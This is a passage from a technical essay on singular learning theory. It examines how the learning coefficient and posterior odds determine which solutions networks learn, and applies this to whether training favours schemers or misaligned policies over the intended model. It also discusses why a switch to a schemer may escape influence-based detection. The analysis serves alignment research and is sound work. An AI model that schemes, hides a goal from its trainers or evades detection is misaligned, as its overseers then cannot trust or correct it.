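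With more than two solutions, the posterior can shift from one solution to another several times as the number of samples grows. Suppose three solutions have λ = 10, 15 and 20, and their losses exceed the lowest by 0.01, 0.001 and 0. Ignoring constants, the simplest has the highest posterior probability up to about 4,700 samples, the middle one up to about 54,500, and the most complex one after that. Watanabe counts such jumps among the problems that singular models create for AI alignment, because the jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

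### What more data does

When two solutions have equal loss, more data increases the posterior odds in favor of the one with the lower λ. But if that solution has a higher loss, more data shrinks the gap that its lower λ can offset, which is at most Δλ · ln n / n.

| n | Log-odds at equal loss, Δλ = 5 | Largest loss gap that Δλ = 5 can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 46 nats | 0.0046 |
| 10^6 | 69 nats | 0.000069 |
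| 10^9 | 104 nats | 1.0 × 10^(−7) |
| 10^12 | 138 nats | 1.4 × 10^(−10) |

The simpler solution remains favored as long as its total extra loss over the whole dataset is smaller than its log-odds advantage at equal loss. Suppose it matches the more complex solution except for occasional lapses, and each lapse adds 5 nats of loss because the correct output gets about 1/150 of the probability it should have. With ten thousand samples, the simpler solution remains favored if it has no more than nine lapses. With a trillion samples, the limit triples to 27, but the permitted rate falls from about one lapse in 1,100 samples to one in 36 billion.

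### A misaligned solution despite a perfect specification

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula with a loss gap to argue that training could produce a misaligned model even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. They imagine trainers who supply a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, so that only the aligned behaviour achieves the lowest population loss. To follow these documents, a model may have to represent many special rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions. A rough strategy that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler.

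The rough strategy then has more posterior mass as long as n/ln n is less than Δλ/Δℓ. With enough data, the posterior moves to the aligned solution, and in their words we "get what we asked for". With less data, we may get a simplified version of that solution. They add that compressing a trained model, for example to run it on a phone, could make the problem worse, because compression usually trades some performance for lower complexity.

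The argument establishes a possibility, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They assume that the lower-order terms cancel, and they don't estimate Δλ or Δℓ for any real case. How plausible it is depends heavily on how often the rough strategy fails. With a trillion samples, a strategy that adds an average of 0.001 nats of loss per sample needs a λ lower by about 36 million to remain more probable, which 72 million additional unused parameters would provide. If it fails on only one sample in a billion, adding 1 nat of loss each time, a difference of about 36 is enough. The concern is therefore greatest for rules that training rarely tests.

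The misaligned solution in this argument is also not a schemer in the usual sense, because it does worse than the aligned solution on some training inputs, whereas a schemer tries to do well on all of them. Applying the argument to SGD requires a further assumption, that the solutions SGD tends to find change over the course of training as the solutions favored by the posterior change with n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base this assumption on experiments with small transformers.

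### Equal on average but different on each sample

So far Δℓ has been a fixed number. But when two solutions make different predictions, the total difference in their training losses also includes the random part of order √n mentioned earlier.

In the worked example, suppose the more complex solution gives exactly the true probabilities and the simpler one is always close to them. The standard deviation of the total difference in loss is then about √(2nΔℓ), or 10.4 nats at n = 54,500, so the reversal could easily come 11,000 samples earlier or later than the formula predicts.

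If the expected losses are equal, only the fluctuation remains in the loss term, and it can be larger than the λ term. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) analyse this case in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. They fit a single S-shaped curve to a target that rises, stays level and then falls. One of the best fits follows the rise and misses the fall. Its mirror image has the same expected loss, but a dataset that happens to contain more samples from the rising side favours the fit that follows the rise.

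For any finite number of such solutions, Nagayasu and Watanabe prove that the expected free energy of the whole model contains an extra term, −μ√n, where μ depends on how the solutions' losses vary from sample to sample. The coefficient of log n becomes an average of the solutions' λ values, weighted by each solution's probability of fitting the sample best. So for large n, random variation in the sample determines which solution has most of the posterior mass.

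Suppose Δλ = 5 and the difference between two solutions' losses on a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. At n = 10^4, the total loss difference fluctuates by about 10 nats, and the λ term is 46 nats. At n = 10^6, the fluctuation is about 100 nats, but the λ term is only 69. So when n is large, a difference in λ reliably decides between equally good solutions only if they make the same predictions on the training distribution.

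### The reinforcement-learning version

Elliott and colleagues derive the same trade-off for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of the loss. The regret of an episode is the best expected return from its starting position minus the return the agent gets. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its regret is the average regret over the episodes it produces.

Their Theorem 4.3 concerns a small region around a policy whose regret is a local minimum. After n episodes, the region's unnormalised posterior mass is approximately a constant factor times

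e^(−n·G_n) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1)

where G_n is an estimate of the policy's regret from the recorded episodes, and λ and m now describe the shape of the regret around the policy. If the simpler of two policies has a regret higher by δG and a λ lower by Δλ, the posterior switches to the more complex policy at a critical dataset size n*, which satisfies n*/ln n* = Δλ/δG.

The theorem needs two assumptions beyond those of the supervised case. Assumption 4.1 requires that no possible episode has negative regret. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes depend on chance. For example, suppose a door leads half the time to a prize worth 1 and otherwise to an empty room. The best expected return is 0.5, so an episode that ends with the prize has a regret of −0.5. The November 2026 version of the paper corrects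 an error that Edmund Lau found in the original wording of this assumption.

Assumption 4.2, a version of the relatively finite variance condition, follows from Assumption 4.1 for every optimal policy, but not for a local minimum with higher regret. In the comparison used to calculate the critical dataset size n*, the simpler policy is such a local minimum. If it is also degenerate, someone has to verify the condition for it before relying on n*. Elliott and colleagues also leave out the smaller terms when they calculate n*, and say that whether this is reasonable is an empirical question. They note that a different prior could delay the switch or prevent it.

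Their conclusion for AI alignment is close to that of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. Theoretical guarantees of safety for such agents, where they exist, assume that training comes close enough to an optimal policy, which is safe. Let δG be the largest regret that counts as close enough, and call any policy with more regret misaligned. The posterior can then favor a misaligned policy over the optimal one if the misaligned policy's λ is lower by more than δG · n/ln n. For δG = 0.001, the required difference is about 72 after a million episodes and 620 after ten million. As before, these figures depend on the scale of the rewards.

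On this view, an agent may fall short of the optimal policy even if the optimisation works properly, because a simpler policy is more probable given the amount of experience so far. Elliott and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why agents sometimes learn a simpler goal than the intended one. They also apply the idea to reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings, which may learn that longer answers are better instead of learning what makes an answer good. Finally, they suggest that an agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources in all of them, if that is simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each. These are interpretations of the theorem, and there is still no formal connection between this posterior and SGD.

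The theory also covers policies with no regret gap. Under Assumption 4.1, an optimal policy has zero regret in every episode it can produce, so its estimated regret is exactly zero on any dataset. Two optimal policies therefore have the same estimated regret even if they act differently, for instance by taking different shortest routes to the same place. No √n term appears, and only λ and the lower-order terms separate them. In supervised learning, two solutions generally have to make the same predictions to avoid the √n term. Extending the theorem to environments that involve luck is an open problem, and Elliott and colleagues mention the work of Nagayasu and Watanabe as a possible starting point.

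### Schemers with and without a loss gap

A schemer that makes exactly the same predictions as the intended model on every training input has the same loss on each one. The conversion rate then applies unchanged, so more data of the same kind will not remove either model's advantage in λ. To remove it, trainers would need data on which the two models behave differently.

The odds can still reverse even if the constant term at first favours the solution with the larger λ. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of transition in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. In a Type-A transition, the posterior moves to a more complex solution with a lower loss, as in the worked example. In a Type-B transition, the losses are equal and the posterior moves to a solution with a smaller λ, while the lower-order terms increase. A Type-B transition could lead towards a schemer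 or away from one, depending on which solution has the smaller λ.

A switch between the intended model and a schemer might also be hard to detect. Lee and colleagues look for transitions by measuring how much the weight given to one training sample affects the loss on another. They predict that this influence can peak when the posterior is split between two solutions, and that the effect is largest for samples on which the solutions' losses differ most. A perfect schemer and the intended model have the same loss on every training sample, so a switch between them should produce almost no peak.

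A schemer that makes even rare mistakes in training can lose the advantage it gets from a lower λ. If its λ is lower by 5 and there are a trillion samples, it becomes less probable than the alternative once its mistakes add more than about 138 nats to its total loss, ignoring the constant term. If the mistakes continue at a fixed rate, enough data will rule it out, however large its advantage in λ.

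The intended model can also be the one with the higher loss. If human raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer, a schemer that predicts their choices, errors included, fits the preference data better than a model that always favours the correct answer. If these errors raise the intended model's loss 0.001 nats per comparison above the schemer's, 100,000 comparisons favour the schemer by 100 nats, while a λ lower by 5 favours the intended model by only 57.6 nats. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the aligned solution has the lowest loss, so that enough data will lead to it. When the data contain systematic errors like these, more data will rule out the intended model.

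## Do networks trained by gradient descent follow the formula?

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, which spreads probability over all parameter settings. SGD instead moves a single setting through parameter space in small steps from a random starting point. If SGD behaved like the posterior, the share of training runs that end near a solution would match that solution's posterior mass. *Patterning* calls this correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and Levine notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning.

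### SGD as a sampler

Langevin dynamics, a relative of SGD that adds random noise to every step of gradient descent, does sample from the posterior. As *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains, if this process runs for long enough, the probability of finding it at a given setting of the weights is proportional to e^(−C/T). C is the total loss over the training set, including a term for the prior, and T is a temperature that measures the strength of the noise. At T = 1 this distribution is the posterior, so the chance of finding the process near a given minimum is proportional to the posterior mass there.

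SGD is noisy because it picks training examples at random at each step. With a constant learning rate (step size), it first heads for a minimum and then bounces around near it. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), the distribution of its positions can approximate the posterior if the learning rate and other settings are tuned appropriately. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that the theory behind this requires bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks generally don't have.

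They propose a different model, in which SGD late in training moves like a fluid seeping through porous rock. In their experiments, the weights eventually spread out more slowly than ordinary random motion would predict. From this model they derive that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, whose temperature depends on λ and on how much of the region SGD can reach. However, the derivation assumes λ is roughly constant within the region, so it describes how SGD distributes itself around one solution and doesn't give the odds between two solutions with different λ.

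Moving between solutions is a separate difficulty. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that gradient descent without noise can get stuck in a local minimum, whereas a sampler with any positive temperature eventually escapes, though this can take a very long time. If every path between two solutions crosses a ridge where the loss is 0.01 nats per sample higher, then with a million samples the ridge is 10,000 nats high in total loss. Langevin dynamics at T = 1 would need very roughly e^(10,000) steps to cross it. At the same n, an advantage of Δλ = 5 adds only 69 nats to the log posterior odds.

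The height of the ridge grows in proportion to n, but the λ term grows only with ln n. So more data makes the formula more accurate, but it also makes it harder for a method that takes small steps to reach the distribution the formula describes. Stronger noise would make the ridge easier to cross, but it corresponds to a smaller β, which lowers the conversion rate.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

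Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, directly compared each function's probability under SGD with its Bayesian probability. In a typical experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same two-class problem, each from a different random start, and stopped each one when it classified the whole training set correctly. They then recorded how each network labelled a set of test inputs, and treated networks that gave identical labels as having learned the same function. They estimated each function's Bayesian probability using Gaussian processes, which approximate the behaviour of very wide networks.

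The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several types of network, several variants of SGD, and data ranging from handwritten digits to film reviews. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training set varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. Settings such as the batch size (the number of examples per step) had smaller effects.

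This is good evidence that SGD roughly follows Bayesian probabilities, but it doesn't test the conversion rate. Mingard and colleagues compared functions at a fixed dataset size. In one version of their calculation, a function that misclassifies any training example has probability zero, and all others keep their prior odds. As with the silver coin, more examples that two functions both classify correctly would not change the odds between them, so the factor n^Δλ could not appear.

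### Estimating λ from a trained network

To test predictions about λ, researchers have to measure it. The method follows from the volume law. Near a solution, the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to E grows as E^(λ−1), and a posterior at inverse temperature β gives each setting a weight of e^(−nβE). Averaging E with these weights gives

average excess loss = λ / (nβ)

For the quadratic minimum with excess loss w², the average is 1/(2nβ), and for the quartic minimum it is 1/(4nβ), as expected from λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4. Lau and colleagues turn this around to get an estimator:

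estimated λ = nβ × (average training loss near w* − training loss at w*), with β = 1/ln n

This β comes from Watanabe, who showed that the average total loss at that temperature has the same leading terms as the free energy. With a million samples, β is about 0.072 and nβ about 72,400. If the loss near a trained network is on average 0.0014 nats higher than at the network itself, the estimated learning coefficient is about 101. The high temperature matters most at local minima that are not global minima. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of this result for reinforcement learning, which at those minima requires β to go to zero as n grows, but more slowly than 1/n.

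Researchers have to estimate the average by sampling, usually with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the trained parameters. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back slightly towards the starting point so that they stay in the neighbourhood. Researchers have to choose the step size, the strength of the pull and the number of steps, and these choices can affect the estimate. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that researchers have nevertheless used SGLD to estimate λ in large networks, and that changes in the estimate during training correspond to changes in behaviour.

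Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices and are among the few deep models with a known λ. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at minima that SGD had found. The true λ is unknown for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they only compared networks with each other.

Estimates for other networks can be visibly wrong. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some very degenerate solutions, although the true λ can't be negative. The solutions were still in the right order. The estimates for the Pythia language models, discussed earlier, may also be unrealistic. Such errors matter less for finding the direction of a change in λ than for calculating odds. At n = 10^6, an error of 10 in Δλ changes the log-odds by 138 nats.

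The ResNet18 experiments also showed that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to networks with a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of about zero. None of these settings appears in the free energy formula, except perhaps through an effective temperature.

### Polygons under SGD

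The small network with polygon-shaped solutions gives the most precise check of the formula for a posterior. The hexagon overtook the pentagon at 600 to 700 samples, close to the predicted 600. Chen and colleagues then trained the same kind of network with SGD on 1,000 samples. They started some runs near a four-sided solution to make transitions easier to observe. They started 400 others at random draws from the posterior given 100 samples.

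The loss fell in steps, with long plateaus at values that match the polygon solutions. Each drop in loss usually came with a rise in estimated λ, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". So the solutions that dominate the posterior also shape the path of SGD.

But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior for 1,000 samples favours the hexagon. Instead, some runs went from the pentagon to a variant of it that always outputs a small constant for the sixth input. This variant has λ = 8.5, like the hexagon, but a higher loss (0.062 compared with 0.048). Ignoring the constant term, the formula therefore favours the hexagon over this variant at every n. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move to the hexagon may be possible but very improbable at any one step.

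They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It states that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. The posterior may also make moves that training doesn't, because two solutions may be too far apart for SGD or separated by a region of high loss. The transitions they observed fit the hypothesis, except for two where their analysis was inconclusive. Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't determine how often training makes a given move, so it doesn't give the odds.

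### A general solution before a memorised one

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a larger network, a transformer with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights, called the task, stay the same within a sequence, and the transformer has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. All the tasks come from a fixed list of M tasks.

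The transformer can learn to do this in two ways. It can memorise the list and work out which task the current sequence uses, or it can apply ridge regression, a standard method for estimating weights that works for any task. Memorising gives a lower loss, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, and a longer list should take more complexity to store. Carroll and colleagues used the formula for two solutions with a loss gap to predict three cases:

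- With few tasks, memorising has both lower loss and lower λ, so training should go straight to it.
- With an intermediate number, ridge regression has the lower λ, so training should approach it first and memorise later.
- With many tasks, the critical dataset size should be so large that training stays with ridge regression until it ends.

The results followed this pattern. With M from 16 to 128, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then switched to memorising. With M of 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. The estimated λ of the memorising transformers increased with M, and rose above that of ridge regression at about the value of M where transformers began to approach ridge regression before memorising.

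Two findings fit the formula less well. The memorising transformers' λ stopped rising above M = 32, perhaps because they no longer memorised the list accurately. The formula also predicts that the posterior eventually favours the memorised solution for any finite M, but in training, transformers above a sharp threshold in M never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including too little training, limited capacity and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian updating, but reach no firm conclusion.

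The paper also estimates λ only for fully trained transformers, so the value for ridge regression comes from runs with many tasks. It assumes that the lower-order terms cancel. The experiment therefore supports the predicted order of the solutions but doesn't test the predicted time of the switch.

### Stages in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning version of the theory in a 13 × 13 grid with walls around the edge. A network with 15 convolutional layers controls a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese by the shortest route. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. The grid is small enough to calculate the regret exactly. The table gives estimates of λ for 25 independent runs.

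| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret stayed almost constant within each phase and dropped quickly between phases, while λ rose. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these runs because those settings produced both transitions most often. In other settings, some or all of the runs went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. In one of those settings, whether a run skipped phase 2 depended only on its random seed.

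During phase 3, λ gradually fell although the mouse's behaviour barely changed. Elliott and colleagues think that SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The theory predicts this move towards lower λ when performance is equal.

### Training time and dataset size

In the gridworld, the agent keeps collecting new episodes, so we can take n to be the number it has seen so far. In the polygon runs, n was fixed, because SGD went through the same 1,000 samples thousands of times. The posterior stayed the same throughout, yet the network passed through several stages. Transitions over training time must therefore have some cause other than a growing n.

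Carroll and colleagues refer to an as yet unknown principle of "dynamic internal model selection", in which loss and λ are both major factors. But there are also explanations that don't involve a posterior. For deep linear networks, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first. It moves from one saddle point (where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions) to the next, and the solutions become more complex. We would expect loss to step down as λ steps up on either account, so we can't tell from this pattern alone whether SGD follows posterior odds.

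### Grokking

Cases in which λ falls while the loss stays about the same would be better evidence. One candidate is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly generalises. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks to add numbers modulo a prime and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. After the training loss was close to zero, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on new examples increased sharply.

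Cullen and colleagues explain this as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising solution with a lower λ. They separate the statistical question of which solution the posterior prefers from the question of when SGD moves between them. Because the dataset is fixed, they don't treat training time as a growing n.

Their formulas for λ support this explanation less than the measurements do. With the prime 53 and 1,024 hidden units, as in their main experiment, the formulas give a λ of at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for the generalising one, but the explanation needs the opposite order. The comparison may be unfair, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and so omits any contribution from that layer. The generalising formula also gives only a reference value. λ would be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct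 units, though it would have to use fewer than about 340 of the 1,024 to get below 27,000.

The runs also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay can make a network simpler on its own, and in Bayesian terms it is part of the prior, which affects the constant term. So λ fell, as predicted, but we can't attribute the fall to the λ term alone.

### Two rules for brackets

Of these experiments, the one in *Patterning* comes closest to a test at equal loss. It trains transformers to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly formed, a task that Li and colleagues introduced in 2025. The training data contain no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Two rules therefore classify every training example correctly. Nested checks that the brackets match up properly, and Equal-Count checks only that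 the two totals are equal. The excluded strings show which rule a trained model has learned, because only Equal-Count accepts them.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet tried to influence which rule the models learn by changing the λ of each solution. They measured how strongly individual training examples affect λ at each solution, and found two types of string with very different effects. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, and adding more of them should raise the λ of Nested. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and adding more of them should raise the λ of Equal-Count. Both rules reject both types, so adding these strings gives the model no direct evidence about which rule is right.

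They then trained 100 new models on each dataset. The score below is the average accuracy on the excluded strings, where a perfect Nested model scores 1 and a perfect Equal-Count model scores 0.

| Training data | Observed change in λ | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | Rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | Falls for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

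With more "almost nested" strings, λ changed as predicted and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. With more "almost equal" strings, λ fell, though it was predicted to rise. Nested still gained relative to Equal-Count, and more models learned Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for their method, which assumes very small ones.

In both cases, the models shifted towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's. This is the strongest evidence here that λ influences which of two equally good solutions SGD finds. The evidence is indirect because the added strings also change the gradients from the first step, which could make one rule easier to learn early in training, regardless of its posterior mass at the end.

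The results on the original data are also hard to reconcile with the size of the effect in the formula. Most models learned Equal-Count, but some learned Nested. If we treat the average score of 0.31 as the share that learned Nested, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 for Equal-Count, or 0.8 nats. Suppose for illustration that n is 10,000 and the constant is zero. To give those odds, Δλ would have to be less than 0.09. With Δλ = 1, the odds would be 10,000 to 1, and we would expect all 100 runs to learn the same rule. Either the two λ values are almost equal, or a constant happens to cancel most of the difference, or the runs don't follow the posterior odds closely.

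### What a direct test would measure

Under the formula, the log-odds between two solutions that fit equally well are linear in ln n, with slope Δλ. One could test this for SGD by training many networks at each of several dataset sizes and counting how many end at each solution. At every size, the examples would have to come from the same distribution, and training would have to run long enough that its length didn't determine the result.

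Suppose Δλ = 1/2 and the two solutions are equally common at 1,000 samples. At 100,000 samples the odds should be 10 to 1, so the simpler solution should appear in about 91% of runs. A few hundred runs at each size would be enough to detect this change. If Δλ = 5, the odds should be 10^10 to 1, and even a million runs would probably all produce the simpler solution. A practical test therefore needs two solutions whose λ values are close together.

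None of the experiments above counts how often SGD ends at each of two equally good solutions as n grows. Chen and colleagues varied n, but they sampled from the posterior, and their solutions had different losses. Mingard and colleagues counted the results of many SGD runs, but didn't track the odds between two solutions as n grew. Wang and Murfet counted runs that ended at equally good solutions, but they changed the mix of training examples, not the number. We therefore have evidence for the order in which SGD visits solutions and the direction in which λ changes, but not for odds that grow as n^Δλ.

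### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory would apply even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior. Skalse co-authored the study by Mingard and colleagues and accepts that training is roughly Bayesian. He argues that a network's inductive bias is determined by which functions its architecture makes simple, and that the theory leaves this out. A function's λ depends on how the model represents it. Skalse describes a model built from polynomials that satisfies all the theory's assumptions but would generalise badly.

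A one-parameter example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w³. If the correct multiplier is 0, the excess loss is proportional to w⁶ and λ = 1/6. For any other correct multiplier, λ = 1/2. A model that multiplies by 4 + w³ can represent the same functions, but now the multiplier with λ = 1/6 is 4. The free energy formula holds for both models, and in both the posterior favours solutions with a low λ, but which functions those are depends on how we wrote the model.

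Murfet replied that neural networks do follow a form of Occam's razor, in the sense that their free energy penalises a high λ. Skalse pointed out that the polynomial model does too, in this sense. Murfet largely accepted the broader point. He agreed that some introductions to the theory could lead readers to think it explains why neural networks generalise, and said that for now he valued it as a way to understand phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training. Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful for that.

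The estimator partly avoids the objection, since an estimate of λ for a trained network already includes the effects of its architecture. However, sampling has to start from the parameters of an actual solution, so researchers need a trained example of each solution they want to compare, as Wang and Murfet had for the two bracket rules. For a solution that no training run has produced, they would have to derive λ from theory, which is possible only for a few simple models.

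## How do the odds in favour of a schemer's simpler goal change?

Published estimates of a schemer's advantage in simplicity are in parameters or bits, so we have to guess how each parameter or bit affects λ before we can apply the conversion rate. The conversions below are illustrations and do not come from the publications that give the estimates. From here on, Δλ means the λ of a model with the intended goal minus that of a schemer, so it is positive when the schemer is simpler.

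### Carlsmith's estimates

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* splits a model into a world model (its knowledge), an optimisation procedure (how it finds ways to achieve a goal) and the goal itself. Hubinger argues that a schemer and a well-intentioned model need essentially the same world model and optimisation procedure, since both have to understand the training tasks and do well on them. The difference in complexity then comes from the goal. A model with the trainers' goal built in has to specify all of that goal. A model that defers to the trainers needs a correct pointer to what they want, and a schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal.

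Carlsmith adopts this split for the sake of argument and tries to estimate how many parameters each goal takes. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Then a concept like honesty takes at most about a million parameters. If the schemer's goal took just one parameter, the schemer would save 999,999, about a millionth of the model.

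This overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to appear honest. Both models already store that concept in their world models, so the comparison should count only the bits needed to turn a stored concept into a goal. Carlsmith pictures the stored concepts as a numbered database, in which simpler concepts might come earlier and so have shorter addresses. If the intended goal were entry 12,634 and some goal that leads to scheming were among the first 100, the schemer's goal would have an address of at most 7 bits, compared with 14 for the intended goal.

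To get an upper limit, he supposes the database has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15. A 50-bit address can distinguish them all, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer has an average address, and each bit takes one parameter to store, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture. He sees no clear reason why a concept that takes more parameters to store should also take more parameters to point at. If pointing at it doesn't take more, the saving could be far below 50.

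### A small share of a large model

Carlsmith calls these savings tiny because he compares them with the model's total capacity. This fits his preferred explanation of why SGD would favour simplicity, which is that simplicity frees parameters for other work. Fifty extra parameters would hardly improve a trillion-parameter model's performance.

However, the parts that two solutions share cancel when their free energies are compared. If their λ values differ by 25, their λ terms differ by 345 nats at a million samples, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion. A difference that takes up a small share of the network's capacity can therefore produce enormous odds. Similarly, requiring ten more coin tosses to land heads makes a sequence 1,024 times less likely, regardless of how many tosses came before.

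The 50 parameters can lower the schemer's λ if it leaves them unused, or its loss if it uses them to improve its predictions, but not both. Even if they only lower the loss, the effect on the posterior may not be small. Suppose, very crudely, that a twenty-billionth of the capacity improves the loss by a twenty-billionth of a nat per token. Over 10^13 tokens, this adds up to 500 nats. However, SGD might not respond to such a slight slope, given the noise in its steps.

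### Four ways to convert 50 parameters

If we accept Carlsmith's upper limit as stated, the odds depend almost entirely on how we convert it. The table omits the constant term except where it is the only term left.

| What the 50 stands for | Δλ | Odds for the schemer at n = 10^6 | At n = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits, each worth a fixed factor of two | – | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 50 independent parameters that need precise values | 25 | 10^150 | 10^300 |
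| 50 bits that each add 0.1 to λ | 5 | 10^30 | 10^60 |
| A discrete choice between regions of the same shape | 0 | Set by the constant | The same |

The first row applies Solomonoff's rule, under which the odds are 2^50 at every n. The second treats each saved parameter as one that the intended model must set precisely and the schemer can leave unused, so each adds 1/2 to Δλ. In the third, each bit adds as much to Δλ as a bit in a noisy program that tolerates four misreadings of it. For the λ term to give odds of only 2^50 at a million samples, each bit would have to add just 0.05 to Δλ.

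For the last row, suppose that each address in the database has its own region of parameter space, and that the loss has the same shape in all of these regions. Pointing at a different concept then moves the model to another region, where the parameters need the same precision. The odds therefore depend on the number and size of the regions. If the regions are equally large, and one address holds the intended goal while 2^40 addresses hold goals that lead to scheming, the odds are about 10^12 to 1 in favour of scheming at every n.

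So the same estimate of 50 parameters can give odds that grow with the dataset or odds that stay the same. To choose between these conversions, we need to know which parameters the training data would constrain in each model.

### Which differences between goals affect λ?

A parameter adds to λ only if small errors in it make the model do worse on training inputs. Much of what we would normally call a schemer's goal therefore adds nothing to λ. Since nearly any long-term goal motivates equally good behaviour in training, Hubinger argues that gradient descent puts no pressure on the content of a schemer's goal, except through regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

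Geometrically, this means the loss is flat in the directions that change the goal's content. The parameters that set it add nothing to λ, and the penalty on large weights affects only the constant term. An elaborate long-term goal can therefore have the same λ as a simple one. This weakens Carlsmith's objection that simplicity arguments predict schemers with bizarre goals, such as maximising hydrogen, because the λ term, even if it favours schemers, need not favour those with the simplest goals.

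The content of the intended goal affects behaviour in training only where training tests it. Suppose specifying that goal takes 50 more parameters than a schemer needs, but only 10 of them affect the model's behaviour on training inputs. Then Δλ is 5 rather than 25. The complexity of human values, on which many simplicity arguments rely, therefore increases λ only to the extent that the training data reflect it.

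More thorough tests of the intended goal wouldn't necessarily increase Δλ, either. A schemer has to behave as the trainers want in the new tests too, so its world model must represent what they want just as precisely as the intended goal does. The added precision then raises the learning coefficient of both models by about the same amount.

The gridworld from the last section is a simple example of this problem. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in every training episode, going to the corner and going to the cheese work equally well. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained this way still head for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. λ can differ between the two policies, even though it doesn't depend on what they would do in those new situations. A network that looks for the cheese uses its cheese detector in every training episode, and errors in the detector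 could send the mouse the wrong way, while a network that always goes to the corner doesn't need a detector. The comparison between a schemer and the intended model likewise depends on the computations each performs in training, even though the worry is about what the schemer does later.

### Many possible goals

A schemer can have many different goals. How much this helps depends on whether the corresponding parameter settings are connected.

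Suppose 50 parameters determine the content of the schemer's goal. If every combination of their values gives a goal that motivates good behaviour in training, these parameters add nothing to λ, because all these goals belong to one large flat region.

Now suppose that only 2^50 separate combinations work, because the settings in between give a muddled goal that makes the model do worse. Each of these solutions needs precise values for all 50 parameters, which adds 25 to its λ. With a million samples, this lowers the log of its posterior mass by 345 nats. Summing the mass of all 2^50 solutions adds back only 50 ln 2, or about 35 nats. With a trillion samples, the reduction grows to 691 nats, while the sum still adds back only 35.

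Under Solomonoff's rule, the two cases would give the same result. Specifying 50 more bits makes each program 2^50 times less probable, and the 2^50 possible programs together make up for this exactly. In a neural network, separate alternatives make up for only part of the probability lost to precision, and that part shrinks as n grows.

It is unclear whether schemer goals form a connected set or are separate. A model might care about gold coins and paperclips in any proportion, which would give a connected set. But if the goal is an address in a database, changing the address gradually may not produce other workable goals along the way. If so, each schemer goal would have about the same λ as a separately addressed intended goal, and the schemer's advantage would come mainly from the number of schemer goals.

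### Parameters that already have a job

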